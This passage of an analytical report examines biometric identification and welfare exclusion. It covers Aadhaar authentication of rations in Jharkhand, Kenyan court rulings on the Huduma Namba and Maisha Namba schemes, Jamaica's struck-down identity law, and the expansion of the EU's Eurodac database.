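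They also argued that most of the harm came from making dealers account for old stock. Using the random difference in recorded stocks, they estimated that if every shop had started from zero, leakage would have fallen by 77% and beneficiaries would have lost nothing. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi called this very speculative. The estimate has some basis, since 15% of shops did start with almost no recorded stock. But it assumes that the extra months with a machine affected the results only by changing the recorded stock, and dealers with eleven months' practice may also have learned how to manipulate the records.

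In their last contribution, *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020), Drèze, Khera and Somanchi wrote that their main concern was the lack of evidence for a sustained fall in leakage, not the lack of a randomised trial. They are right that this evidence was missing, because nobody in the exchange had data from after the rule returned. Muralidharan and colleagues make the stronger case on the narrower question of what caused the drop in July 2017.

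### What Andhra Pradesh did differently

The same three economists had earlier run a randomised study in eight districts of Andhra Pradesh with about 20 million rural people. The state used biometric Smartcards there to pay pensions and wages on a public works scheme. Leakage from the works scheme fell by 41%. Workers' weekly earnings from it rose by 24% while the government spent no more, so the extra money came from what officials had been stealing. Payments also arrived sooner, and people spent less time collecting them.

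Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint checks over several years and allowed payments without a successful scan. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, officials could take fingerprints on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the claimant. After two years, fewer than half of payments were biometrically authenticated. Jharkhand extended its system to more than 90% of households in six months. In the Andhra Pradesh study, 93% of respondents viewed the reform favorably, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

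This comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to manual overrides, because Andhra Pradesh was paying out cash and Jharkhand grain, ghost workers were a real problem in Andhra Pradesh, and overrides were not assigned at random. The Jharkhand results still suggest that overrides reduce losses, since the losses in the fingerprint stage fell on exactly the people an override would have helped.

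Drèze, Khera and Somanchi attribute the difference between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand to technology, and think smartcards that work offline suit rural shops better than Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute it to politics. They argue that Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service while Jharkhand wanted to save money, and that each state set its override rules accordingly. Their critics reply that this is little comfort to people whose government wants to save money.

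People must also be able to use the override. Jharkhand officially offered a text-message code as a fallback, but few ration-card holders have a working phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar. In Krishna district of Andhra Pradesh, village revenue officers could authorise a transaction when the machine failed. Even so, 2% of people surveyed there in 2018–19 reported being refused rations because of the technology, although the surveyors found that officials fixed the problem quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so this is probably close to the best case.

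### Cancelled cards and hunger deaths

Some households lost their place on the ration list. In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The government later cited the cancellation of "fake" cards as one of its achievements. Its totals for cards cancelled in 2017 ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

Muralidharan and colleagues checked this against their sample. The state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards, and 26 of those belonged to households that could not be traced, as The Wire reported. The other 88% belonged to real families. In the ten study districts, the state deleted about 6% of all cards between October 2016 and May 2018, three times the share of the previous two years. It deleted 36% of the cards not linked to Aadhaar and 2% of the linked ones. Nobody told the households that their cards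 had been cancelled, according to Business Standard's *90 pc ration cards cancelled in J'kand genuine*.

The Wire went too far in concluding that all of these families qualified for rations, because a household can be real without being eligible. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accept that some may not have qualified, but they expect the number to be small, because most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility.

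Deletion also makes the official linking rate hard to interpret. In July 2026 the central government said 99.7% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. A state can raise that percentage by helping people link their cards or by deleting unlinked cards. The same month, a parliamentary committee noted that nearly 7.9 million ration places were vacant and urged the government to fill them with eligible households, according to *Panel Recommends Expanding Food Security Coverage, SMART-PDS* (2026).

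The best-known case of a cancelled ration card is that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old from Simdega district who died on 28 September 2017. Neighbours and activists said that she had been asking for rice and that there was none in the house. The state government blamed malaria, but its food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Reports of other suspected starvation deaths followed, but the government of the time never accepted that anyone had died of hunger, according to SabrangIndia's *90% of cancelled ration cards in Jharkhand genuine finds J-PAL study*.

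In Santoshi Kumari's case, both sides agree on the cancellation and the reason for it but disagree about the medical cause of death. Both explanations could be true, because a badly undernourished child can also die of an infection. Press reports of this kind can establish that a family lost its food and how, but they cannot provide a death toll, because reporters look for deaths in families that have lost a card and do not compare them with similar families that kept theirs. The experiment cannot provide one either. It found no average effect on two measures of household diet, but an average over thousands of households would barely change if a few went without, and the economists took those measurements before the supply cuts began.

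### Failed scans and lost benefits

National figures on Aadhaar mostly count failed checks. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. UIDAI counted a person as a success if a repeat attempt worked on the same day. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* gives a more recent failure rate of 6.5%, based on 20.3 million failures in 312 million biometric checks a month. But it also mentions 96 million biometric checks a day, which would be almost 3 billion a month, so the 6.5% needs a better source.

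The government has published little that would help. In April 2022 members of parliament asked about a 12% authentication failure rate, and that July they asked about an 18% rate. Both times the minister blamed worn fingerprints, badly placed fingers and network faults, and gave no rate (Ministry of Electronics and IT, *Failure of Biometric Authentication of Aadhaar*, 2022; *Failure of Biometric Authentication*, 2022). In July 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard that high failure rates could be excluding eligible people, and called for a review (Biometric Update, *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*).

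Policy Circle is wrong to treat each failed check as a person "denied access", because many people try again. The mistake matters because UIDAI recorded 2.31 billion authentications of all kinds in November 2025, so even a 1% failure rate would mean 23 million failures in a month. In a 2018 survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries got through on the first attempt, but about 96% did within four. Someone who fails three times and then succeeds adds three failures to the statistics but still takes home a full ration. Others may use a texted code, send a relative with better fingerprints, or come back the next day and lose a morning's wages.

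The count of failed fingerprint checks also misses people who lose rations for other reasons. A widow whose ration card is not linked to her Aadhaar number never reaches the scanner, so her loss produces no failed check. The same is true of a family whose card the state has deleted, and of a customer whose fingerprint scans correctly at a shop with no grain. Most of the losses in Jharkhand were of these kinds. A state could therefore report a failure rate near zero even though many eligible people were losing their rations.

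Surveys that ask people what they received are a better guide. In a large national survey in 2019, 1.5% of respondents reported losing rations because of an Aadhaar problem and 3.2% for other reasons. Aadhaar was thus one obstacle among several, and usually not the largest. However, the survey also found that Aadhaar problems disproportionately excluded homeless and third-gender people from welfare.

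In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government had ever surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits after failing a biometric check. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), listed other ways to authenticate but gave no number. A March 2026 answer, *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure*, confirmed that UIDAI keeps no information on the purpose of a check, so it cannot tell a failed ration claim from a failed bank login. The departments that run the schemes can make that distinction, and they could follow up each failure to see whether the person eventually received the benefit.

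Since July 2025, mothers and young children have needed a face match or a texted code to collect take-home food under a national nutrition scheme. The responsible ministry reported in 2026 that 97.87% of eligible people had passed, which leaves 932,322 who had not. According to South First, the ministry was asked how many of them had gone without food and did not say.

By law, no eligible person may lose a benefit because a check fails, and officials must accept another form of identification. Jharkhand's experience in 2017 shows that such a rule needs a procedure at the shop counter and someone with the authority to use it. The question may soon arise for a different document, because a central government minister announced on 30 October 2026 that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, and the plan is to use voter cards instead. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of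 voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) warns that the current revision of the electoral roll has already removed about 130 million names, and that many of the people removed are poor and could lose their benefits along with their vote.

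## Kenya and Jamaica: courts that stopped national identity schemes

Kenya set out to build a system much like Aadhaar, and its High Court has restricted or halted the project several times since 2020. Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a national identity law in 2019, before the scheme had started. The Kenyan judges objected mainly to missing safeguards, while the Jamaican judges objected to forcing people to enrol at all.

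### Huduma Namba and the 2020 ruling

In November 2018 Kenya's National Assembly created the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS) through a miscellaneous amendments act, a law that changes many statutes at once. NIIMS was to hold personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner in one place. It would give each of them a number, the Huduma Namba, draw records from other agencies' databases, and support the printing of documents such as birth certificates and driving licences. The act's definition of biometrics included fingerprints, irises, voice, earlobe shape and DNA, and the act also provided for collecting GPS coordinates. In March 2019 the government began collecting people's data nationwide.

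Three organisations sued in the High Court of Kenya, which ruled on their case in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). The Nubian Rights Forum told the court that members of the minority it represents already face extra demands for proof when they apply for identity papers. It feared that a new system that required those papers and controlled access to healthcare, cash transfers and fertiliser subsidies would exclude them further. Its expert witness, Anand Venkatanarayanan, who had also given evidence against Aadhaar in India, told the judges that NIIMS had a similar design. He said that because fingerprints change with age, no matching threshold would catch every duplicate enrolment without also rejecting some first-time applicants.

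The three judges accepted most of the scheme. They held that NIIMS needed biometrics for its stated purposes, and that those purposes were in the public interest. They found no discrimination against Nubians, reasoning that any unfairness came from other laws on identity documents, which this case did not challenge. They agreed that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might be left out, but did not think this was enough to make NIIMS unconstitutional.

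The Kenyan judges barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. The government had already said it would collect neither, so the order changed little at the time. But the act as written would have let officials start collecting DNA later without asking Parliament again. After the ruling, they would need a specific law with its own safeguards.

The court allowed the rest of NIIMS to go ahead "only on condition that an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework" came first. Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act after the hearings ended, and the judges thought it contained most of the right principles. But Kenya had not yet appointed a data commissioner or written the regulations the Act depended on. No rules governed the security of NIIMS, and the government gave the court no convincing reason for their absence. The law also did not adequately protect children's biometrics.

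The order did not name anyone to certify that the new framework was good enough, so in practice the government could decide for itself that it had met the condition, and anyone who disagreed would have to sue. The Nubian community appealed within weeks. Its lawyer, Yussuf Bashir, argued that the court should have found the design itself flawed, and said that the government had already announced it would roll out the rest of the project (Muthoni, 2020, *Huduma Namba war lands in Appeals Court*).

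### The missing impact assessment

On 18 November 2020 the interior minister announced the rollout of Huduma cards. The Katiba Institute, which litigates on Kenya's constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai went to court. They relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires an impact assessment before any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it carries. The government had not carried one out.

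The government argued that the Act's new duty could not apply to the mass collection, which it had finished before the Act came into force on 25 November 2019. This was a respectable argument, since courts normally presume that a statute is not retroactive. Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya rejected it in *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021). He reasoned that the constitution already required the state to protect privacy, and the Act only gave effect to that duty. He said the state had "put the cart before the horse" by collecting the data first, and had to accept the consequences. He also noted that the data commissioner, who sided with the government, wanted the applicants to use the Act's complaints procedure while arguing that section 31 did not cover the data.

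On 14 October 2021 Ngaah quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before processing the data and issuing the cards. He did not forbid the rollout outright, partly because nobody had made clear to him whether it was still going on. He also did not order the government to delete any data. The government had already held the biometrics for two and a half years, so an assessment could affect how officials used them, but it came too late to affect their collection. Ngaah did not specify what should happen if the assessment found serious risks.

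The same court was harsher on a private company. In 2025, allAfrica reported, it ordered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises and faces, to permanently delete Kenyans' biometric data. Worldcoin too had lacked a proper impact assessment, though the judge also found that it had obtained consent unlawfully by offering cryptocurrency. So a Kenyan court can order an organisation to delete biometric data collected without a proper impact assessment, although it did not order the state to do so.

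The government asked the Court of Appeal for a stay, an order suspending Ngaah's ruling during the appeal. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges refused because the government was already complying and there was nothing left to suspend. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes the 2021 ruling as the beginning of the end for Huduma Namba. The ruling was probably only part of the cause, because Kenya also elected a new president in August 2022.

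### Maisha Namba

The new government's version, Maisha Namba, had much the same parts: a unique personal identifier, a card with a chip, a digital ID and a master population register. In December 2023 the High Court halted all of it, again because the government had not done an impact assessment. Officials almost certainly knew about this requirement, since they had been through a lawsuit over it two years earlier.

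The halt lasted about two months. Justice John Chigiti lifted his order in February 2024 when he learned that a similar case was before the court's constitutional division (The Standard, *High Court lifts order stopping Maisha Namba rollout*). The campaign group Haki na Sheria had meanwhile filed a broader challenge on grounds that included privacy and discrimination against marginalised communities (Privacy International, *Haki na Sheria v Maisha Namba*). Justice Lawrence Mugambi stopped the rollout again at the group's request on 25 July 2024 (Muthoni, 2024, *High Court slams brakes on Maisha Namba rollout*).

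Mugambi reversed himself on 12 August. According to allAfrica, he found that an earlier case by the Katiba Institute had already settled whether the rollout could proceed, so the court could not hear that question again. He also accepted the government's public interest argument, ruling that suspending registration had a "very direct and immediate negative impact on very large populations" (quoted in Walter, 2024, *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*). Without an identity card, a Kenyan may be unable to get a driving licence or register a business.

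According to *High Court Allows Rollout Of Maisha Namba*, on the news site Viral Tea, the government had told the court that the backlog of identity cards stood at 1,215,095 on 31 July and was growing by 10,000 a day. At that rate, the July order could have added only about 60,000 by the end of the month, so most of the backlog was older, although the first halt may have contributed to it. The argument still worked. By then, stopping the new card meant stopping identity cards altogether, so a judge could not pause the project without making people wait for a document they needed.

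Lifting the interim order let Maisha Namba grow while its constitutionality was still undecided. The rollout had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026, according to *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with the backlog. At 10,000 new applications a day, about seven million people would have applied in those two years, so one of the numbers is probably wrong or covers something narrower.

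### How a refugee record blocked citizenship

Haki na Sheria had particular reason to worry about linking population records. It works with communities in northern Kenya, where tens of thousands of Kenyan Somalis could not get identity cards because a database listed them as refugees. Kenyans call the problem double registration.

From 1991 until mid-2014 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered refugees on Kenya's behalf, many of them Somalis in the camps at Dadaab. Severe drought in the 1990s drove Kenyan families from their homes, and some went to the camps and registered as refugees to get food, shelter or medical care. Many of these Kenyans were children. One man told Human Rights Watch (2025) that his parents took him to a camp when he was eight, after all 50 of their cows had died. Other Kenyans stayed only a few hours before going home with food.

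Every Kenyan has to apply for a national identity card at 18. Officials compare the applicant's fingerprints and personal details with the list of refugees and reject anyone who appears on it. When a Kenyan is wrongly rejected, the fingerprint match is typically correct, because the applicant did register at a refugee camp. The mistake is that officials treat the refugee record as evidence that the person is not Kenyan. With better scanners, officials would have rejected these applicants more reliably.

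UNHCR and the government had created the record to decide who should receive aid, and officials then used it to decide who was a citizen. A state could reasonably make some comparison of this kind to stop foreigners from obtaining citizens' cards. UNHCR says that Kenya's National Registration Bureau also took refugees' fingerprints at the time, which allowed the bureau to identify Kenyans among them. But 15 of the 16 people Human Rights Watch interviewed remembered only UNHCR staff registering them. In 2016 the government took over refugee registration and gained access to UNHCR's system, including the fingerprints. UNHCR did not tell the people whose data it was sharing, and they had no procedure for getting their records removed.

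For years afterwards, people without a card could not open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. One man completed an information technology course but could not formally graduate because he needed a national ID to rent the gown. In May 2021 two people set off for Nairobi to tell members of parliament about life without documents. Police stopped them at a checkpoint, found they had no IDs and held them until the next day.

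Human Rights Watch estimates that 40,000 Kenyans were in the refugee records. The estimate is rough, because it gives the same number for those still without their rights after January 2022, when some had already received identity cards. There are firmer figures for people whom government vetting committees had cleared as Kenyans. The High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) gives 14,762 for Garissa county and two different figures for Wajir, 4,952 and 4,592. Clearance often changed nothing. Sahal Abdi Amin, one of the petitioners, was eight when his uncle registered him at a refugee camp in 2003. A committee cleared him in August 2020, but officials left his name in the refugee database.

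Haki na Sheria and three individuals filed their petition in August 2021. They asked the court to order the government to issue identity cards to everyone the committees had cleared, remove those people's names from the refugee database, and create a fair procedure for the rest. Five months later the government announced cards for 14,000 people in Garissa. The director of national registration apologised for the delay and blamed legal hurdles, according to The Standard's *14,000 Kenyans in refugee camps to get ID cards*.

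In court, however, the government argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune by posing as refugees, which is a crime, and that it needed time to vet people so that only real citizens received cards. Justice John Onyiego agreed that they had lied, but he blamed the state for leaving them without food, water and healthcare. He held that a citizen by birth does not lose citizenship by registering as a refugee. On 21 January 2025 he gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee records everyone it had cleared. He also ordered it to set up or revive the vetting committees, start screening the others within six months, and report back to the court. He refused to declare unvetted people citizens himself.

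Onyiego did not stop UNHCR from sharing data with the government. The petitioners had argued that the agency violated their rights by collecting their data without informed consent and handing it over without an impact assessment. He replied that UNHCR and Kenya's refugee department were "like twin brothers or sisters" who share information for policy and planning, and that the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. UNHCR did not take part in the case. The judge also excluded an expert report from Privacy International because nobody had asked permission to file it. The ruling therefore gives wrongly listed people a way out of the database, but officials may still check every 18-year-old against it.

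That way out depends on the officials who failed to act before. Global Issues' *Stateless at Home* (2026) reports that Kenya's refugee commissioner said the government had noticed double registration in 2016. In April 2026, more than a year after the judgment, the article described Kenyan Somalis as still struggling to reclaim their citizenship.

### Jamaica strikes down a compulsory register

Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of December 2017 went further than Kenya's law by making failure to register a crime. Everyone would have to give biometrics to a central databank and obtain a card, which they would need for government services. Companies could also use it to check customers. Biometric Update's *Jamaica's Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system* notes that the government had not yet determined which biometrics it would take.

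Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the Act before it came into operation. On 12 April 2019, three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica ruled unanimously in his favour in *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica*.

The court applied the proportionality test from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 Canadian decision, which has much the same stages as the test in the Aadhaar case. A useful purpose is not enough to pass it. If a voluntary card would give people reliable identification, the government has to explain why it needs to prosecute those who don't want one.

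The judges found that compulsory biometric identification violated the right to privacy. They considered the Act in light of Jamaica's constitutional history and saw the move to digital identification as a significant change in Jamaican society, according to Digital Watch's *Supreme Court declares Jamaica Digital ID unconstitutional*. In their view, the system would not only identify people but also build up a store of biographical information that the state could use for surveillance. Justice Chandrachud had made a similar argument half a year earlier in his dissent on Aadhaar, which Chief Justice Bryan Sykes found more persuasive than the Indian majority's opinion.

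A majority of India's Supreme Court had upheld Aadhaar for welfare under its own version of the test. One difference is that the Indian judges weighed a claimant's privacy against the same claimant's right to food, whereas Jamaica's Act applied to everybody, under threat of prosecution, including people who wanted nothing from the state.

The court could have removed the unconstitutional sections and kept the rest. Instead, it declared the whole Act void because it decided that what remained "could not stand", in Sykes's words (Jamaicans for Justice, *NIDS struck down!*, 2019). The government said it respected the ruling and would study it before responding more fully (Greaves, *Jamaican government to review Supreme Court ruling on NIDS*). In 2021 Parliament passed a replacement law that made registration voluntary.

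### Procedure and substance

Kenya's October 2021 court order required the government to complete a step it had skipped. A government can comply with such an order by writing a document, without changing the system. The order delayed the Huduma card, but within two years the government was going ahead with a renamed successor that had a central register and a number for everyone. After Jamaica's ruling, by contrast, the government needed a new law to have any national identity scheme, and that law could not simply repeat the compulsion in the old one.

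These cases do not show that rulings on substance are always stronger than rulings on procedure. Kenya's ban on collecting DNA and GPS coordinates without specific legislation was also a ruling on substance, but the government said it did not intend to collect them. The Indian Supreme Court ruled on substance too, and let most of Aadhaar continue. Procedural cases are also easier to win. The Katiba Institute only had to show that an assessment did not exist, whereas Robinson had to persuade judges that a national policy violated the constitution.

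Timing also explains part of the difference. The Jamaican judges ruled before anybody depended on the new card, so striking down the Act disrupted no one's life. Mugambi faced more than a million pending applications, and his July order lasted 18 days. If a Kenyan court had required an assessment in early 2019, before fingerprinting began, it would have had much less to weigh against it, but the Data Protection Act did not exist yet.

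Even in Jamaica, the ruling removed only the legal duty to register. Aadhaar was also officially voluntary, but it became hard to live without once banks and public offices began to require it. A Jamaican bank that accepted only the new card could put similar pressure on customers without the threat of prosecution.

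## Eurodac: from asylum claims to policing and migration control

Legislators made the main decisions about Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum claims, whereas judges decided how far the Indian, Kenyan and Jamaican schemes could go.

Eurodac went into operation in January 2003 to support the Dublin system, the rules that decide which European country must handle an asylum claim. A country can be responsible because the person first entered the EU there without permission. If Greek border police fingerprint a man who has arrived by boat, and he later applies for asylum in Germany, German officials can match his prints to the Greek record in Eurodac and ask Greece to take the case. According to the *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database, new asylum applications matched an earlier application in another country 210,471 times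 in 2025.

### Three laws

The EU passed the first Eurodac regulation in 2000 and replaced it in 2013. The current regulation has applied since 12 June 2026. In the table, most details of the first law come from the legal scholar Steve Peers, in *Resistance is futile* (2024), and those of the current law come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024).

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
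|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Dublin system | Dublin system; terrorism and serious crime | Ten, including asylum, resettlement, control of irregular migration, child protection, policing, support for visa and travel checks, and statistics |
| People covered | Applicants for refugee status; people caught crossing a border irregularly; optional checks on people staying illegally | The same, plus applicants for subsidiary protection (for people who do not qualify as refugees) | The same, with registration of people staying illegally now compulsory, plus resettlement cases, people rescued at sea and, from June 2029, people under temporary protection |
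| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Data held | Fingerprints, sex, details of the case | The same | Also a facial image, names, nationality, date and place of birth, travel document details with a scanned copy, and any security flag |
| Retention | Asylum applicants 10 years; irregular crossers 2 years; illegal stay not stored | 10 years; 18 months; not stored | 10 years; 5 years; 5 years; between 1 and 5 years for the new groups, renewable for temporary protection |
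| Access | Asylum and immigration authorities | Also police and Europol, the EU police agency | Also visa and travel-authorisation officials; countries may add intelligence services |

The 2013 law changed access to the records much more than their contents. Police searches began in July 2015. The law also reopened the records of recognised refugees, which the 2000 law had blocked. Police could search them for three years after the person received protection, and then a new block applied. In 2025 this block covered 1.63 million of the 7.1 million sets of fingerprints in the database. The 2024 law removes the block, so police can search a refugee's record until Eurodac deletes it.

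Before 2026 Eurodac held no names, so officials could use it to link two sets of fingerprints but not to find out who somebody was. Jacob (2025) points out in *Managing migration through data* that this made it unsuitable for identifying people whom a country wanted to deport. Many countries of origin want a copy of an identity document before they will take someone back, and the new records can include one.

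The database will probably also grow. In 2025 countries sent Eurodac 171,227 sets of fingerprints from irregular crossings and 283,879 from people found staying illegally. The old system deleted the first group after 18 months and never stored the second, so at the end of the year it held only about 200,000 sets from irregular crossings. If countries keep sending both at the 2025 rate and Eurodac stores each set for five years, it will eventually hold about 2.3 million sets from these two groups. This estimate is rough because arrivals vary and younger children are now included.

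Officials must already photograph people's faces, but Eurodac cannot yet compare the photographs. It only stores them and returns them when fingerprints match. eu-LISA has until June 2027 to study whether face comparison would be reliable enough, including for children. The law requires the software within a year of the study's conclusion and does not make this depend on a favourable result.

### How a police request works

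Suppose detectives find a fingerprint at the scene of an armed robbery. They cannot search Eurodac directly. Under the 2024 law, the normal procedure is as follows:

1. The detectives first search their own country's biometric databases and the fingerprint systems of the other member states. They can leave out a country if they have good reason to think the search would not identify anyone, for example because the case has no link to it.
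2. Their unit, which must be on a national list, submits an electronic request with reasons. The case must involve terrorism or a listed serious offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The unit must show that the search is necessary in a specific case and that it has reasonable grounds to expect a substantial contribution to the investigation.
3. A verifying authority checks whether the request meets the conditions. In an emergency it may send the search first and check afterwards. If it then finds the search unjustified, everyone who received data must erase it.
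4. The verifying authority forwards the request, without the reasons, through the country's single access point to Eurodac.
5. Eurodac normally has 24 hours to respond. A full set of prints produces a hit or no hit, while a mark from a crime scene produces a list of the closest candidates. After a hit, the police receive the data in every matching record.
6. The police may use the data only for that case. They must erase it after a month unless the investigation still needs it.

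The main safeguard in this procedure is the verifying authority, which is itself a crime-fighting body rather than a court. It can belong to the same organisation as the detectives, but it must be separate from their unit and may not take instructions from them on the outcome. Eurodac never receives the reasons for a request, so eu-LISA cannot question them. An independent body in each country must audit a sample of requests every year.

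The 2024 law relaxed some of these conditions. Police can now search by name or document number when they have no fingerprint. They can also search Eurodac when another database has already produced a match. Legislators justified this by the need to catch suspects who use several identities.

### How often the police search

Police have made little use of Eurodac so far. eu-LISA gives these totals:

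| Year | National police searches | Europol searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 |

That makes 9,257 searches in ten and a half years. In 2025, such searches made up less than 0.1% of the fingerprint sets that countries and Europol sent to Eurodac. National police got 35 hits that year, and eu-LISA publishes no figure for Europol.

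Dividing hits by searches would not give a success rate. Hungary recorded 16 hits from six searches, presumably because one search can match several records. The hits also seem to come only from searches with full sets of prints, whereas about three-quarters of 2025 searches used marks of the kind found at crime scenes.

The figures are good evidence that police did not routinely trawl Eurodac under the 2013 law, but weaker evidence that the legal conditions were the reason. The same conditions applied throughout the EU, yet Germany and Austria made 323 of the 362 national searches in 2025 and most countries made none. The yearly total also rose tenfold between 2020 and 2023 under the same law, then fell by almost half. The number of requests that verifying authorities refused would be better evidence of the conditions' effect, but eu-LISA's statistics do not include it.

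Police may also have had other ways to access the same fingerprints. EU law leaves countries free to process data intended for Eurodac in their own national databases, and eu-LISA does not count searches of those databases.

### Links to the EU's other databases

The EU runs several other large databases on foreigners and borders. The Visa Information System holds visa applications, the Entry/Exit System records border crossings, and the Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts on wanted or missing people. A travel authorisation system, ETIAS, will screen visitors who don't need a visa. Two 2019 regulations make these databases interoperable, meaning officials can search them together or exchange records between them.

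The connection has four main parts. A search portal sends one query to several databases. A shared matching service stores and compares biometric templates. A common identity repository holds names, travel document details, fingerprints and facial images. Eurodac's own central system keeps the rest of the asylum record, such as the place and date of the application. The fourth part, the multiple-identity detector, searches for people who appear in different databases under different identities.

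When someone applies online for an ETIAS travel authorisation, the system checks their name, date of birth and passport details against Eurodac to see whether they have previously left the EU under a deportation order. If they have, a national official can read their Eurodac record before deciding on the application. Visa officials can consult Eurodac in a similar way. Information that someone first gave to support an asylum claim can therefore affect, years later, whether they may visit Europe.

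Interoperability also lets the police first check whether the common repository holds data on a person. According to the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* (2024), they can do this without meeting the conditions for access to the databases themselves. If the check shows that Eurodac has a record, they can skip the searches in step 1. They still need the verifying authority's approval to see the record, but by then they know that the person has probably claimed asylum or come to the attention of the migration authorities.

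The repository separates each database's records logically, through software and access rules. The majority judges in India's Aadhaar case were reassured by a legal ban on merging separate stores of data. EU law instead requires links between the databases and regulates who may use them.

### The 2026 rollout

The new Eurodac started on 12 June 2026, the same day as the EU's wider package of asylum and migration laws. By 1 June, only 11 of the 27 member states had said they were fully set up, as Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* reported. Slovenia's parliament passed the necessary law after the launch. Poland used the system from the start, although its government refused to carry out all of the wider package.

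An update caused a Eurodac outage on the first morning of the EU's migration pact. The Dutch immigration service confirmed the problem and thought it affected several countries, according to Nieuws.nl's *Storing Eurodac op eerste dag migratiepact* (2026). In Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*, a Commission spokesman called first-day glitches normal and said member states were gradually connecting.

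Parts of the wider network were also unfinished in June 2026. eu-LISA was still working on Eurodac's link to the multiple-identity detector, and ETIAS had not yet started. The shared matching service, however, had gone live for the visa and entry/exit databases in 2025, according to eu-LISA's *2025 Year in Review*, and the new Eurodac connected to it at launch.

Eurodac has improved records but has not settled the political dispute it was built to address. Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* describes a continuing argument over which country should take responsibility for the people the database identifies.

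### Why legislators expanded it and why critics object

The European Parliament and Council gave deportation as one main reason for the 2024 expansion. National authorities have trouble identifying people who have no right to stay, and the legislators argued that better records would speed up returns and shorten detention. They gave crime as another reason, because police sometimes have only a fingerprint or a name, and the person may not be in any criminal database.

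Jacob adds that no EU database had previously recorded undocumented people as a group. Peers objects that the EU did not need Eurodac for returns, because SIS already contains deportation decisions and entry bans. The two overlap somewhat, but SIS has these alerts only for people against whom a country has already made a decision, while Eurodac can also cover someone the police have just found without papers. Some new record was therefore plausibly needed, but it is harder to see why every irregular crosser's record has to last five years. Jacob notes that this matches the length of a possible entry ban, but many of these people will never receive one.

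Peers's more general complaint is that the Commission proposed the changes without an impact assessment specifically for them. It gave reasons for each change, but no detailed statistical analysis. For example, it justified keeping refugees' data for ten years by saying they might move to another country without permission. Resettled refugees' data is kept for only five years, on the ground that most will have gained long-term residence or citizenship by then. Peers asks why other refugees are treated differently, since the same reasoning could apply to them.

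The treatment of children is the most sensitive change. The Commission argued that fingerprinting younger children would help reunite them with their parents. Vavoula doubts that a child's biometrics will stay reliable throughout the ten-year retention period, which for a six-year-old lasts until age 16. The law forbids any "form of force" against children who refuse, but then allows "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort where national law permits it. Vavoula reasonably calls this contradictory. Police need extra grounds for suspicion to use a record against a child under 14, which is a real safeguard but does not limit collection.

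Officials must also record when a security check suggests that someone could threaten internal security. This security flag applies only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or another listed offence. No conviction is required, and countries may restrict a person's right to see the flag. Vavoula warns that the law does not make clear whether the flag is a ticked box or a written description, and that it may influence the asylum decision. EUAA's *Eurodac system*, part of the EU asylum agency's 2026 report, also notes concern that the new database could lead officials to treat applicants as potential threats.

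The new law also lets countries share data with governments outside the EU to deport someone. They must tell the person that they may share the data, and they must not reveal the asylum claim. Vavoula objects that the law sets no limit on which categories of data they may send and gives children no specific protection. The claim may also be hard to keep secret, because a government that receives a deportation request from Europe could guess that one of its critics had sought asylum there.

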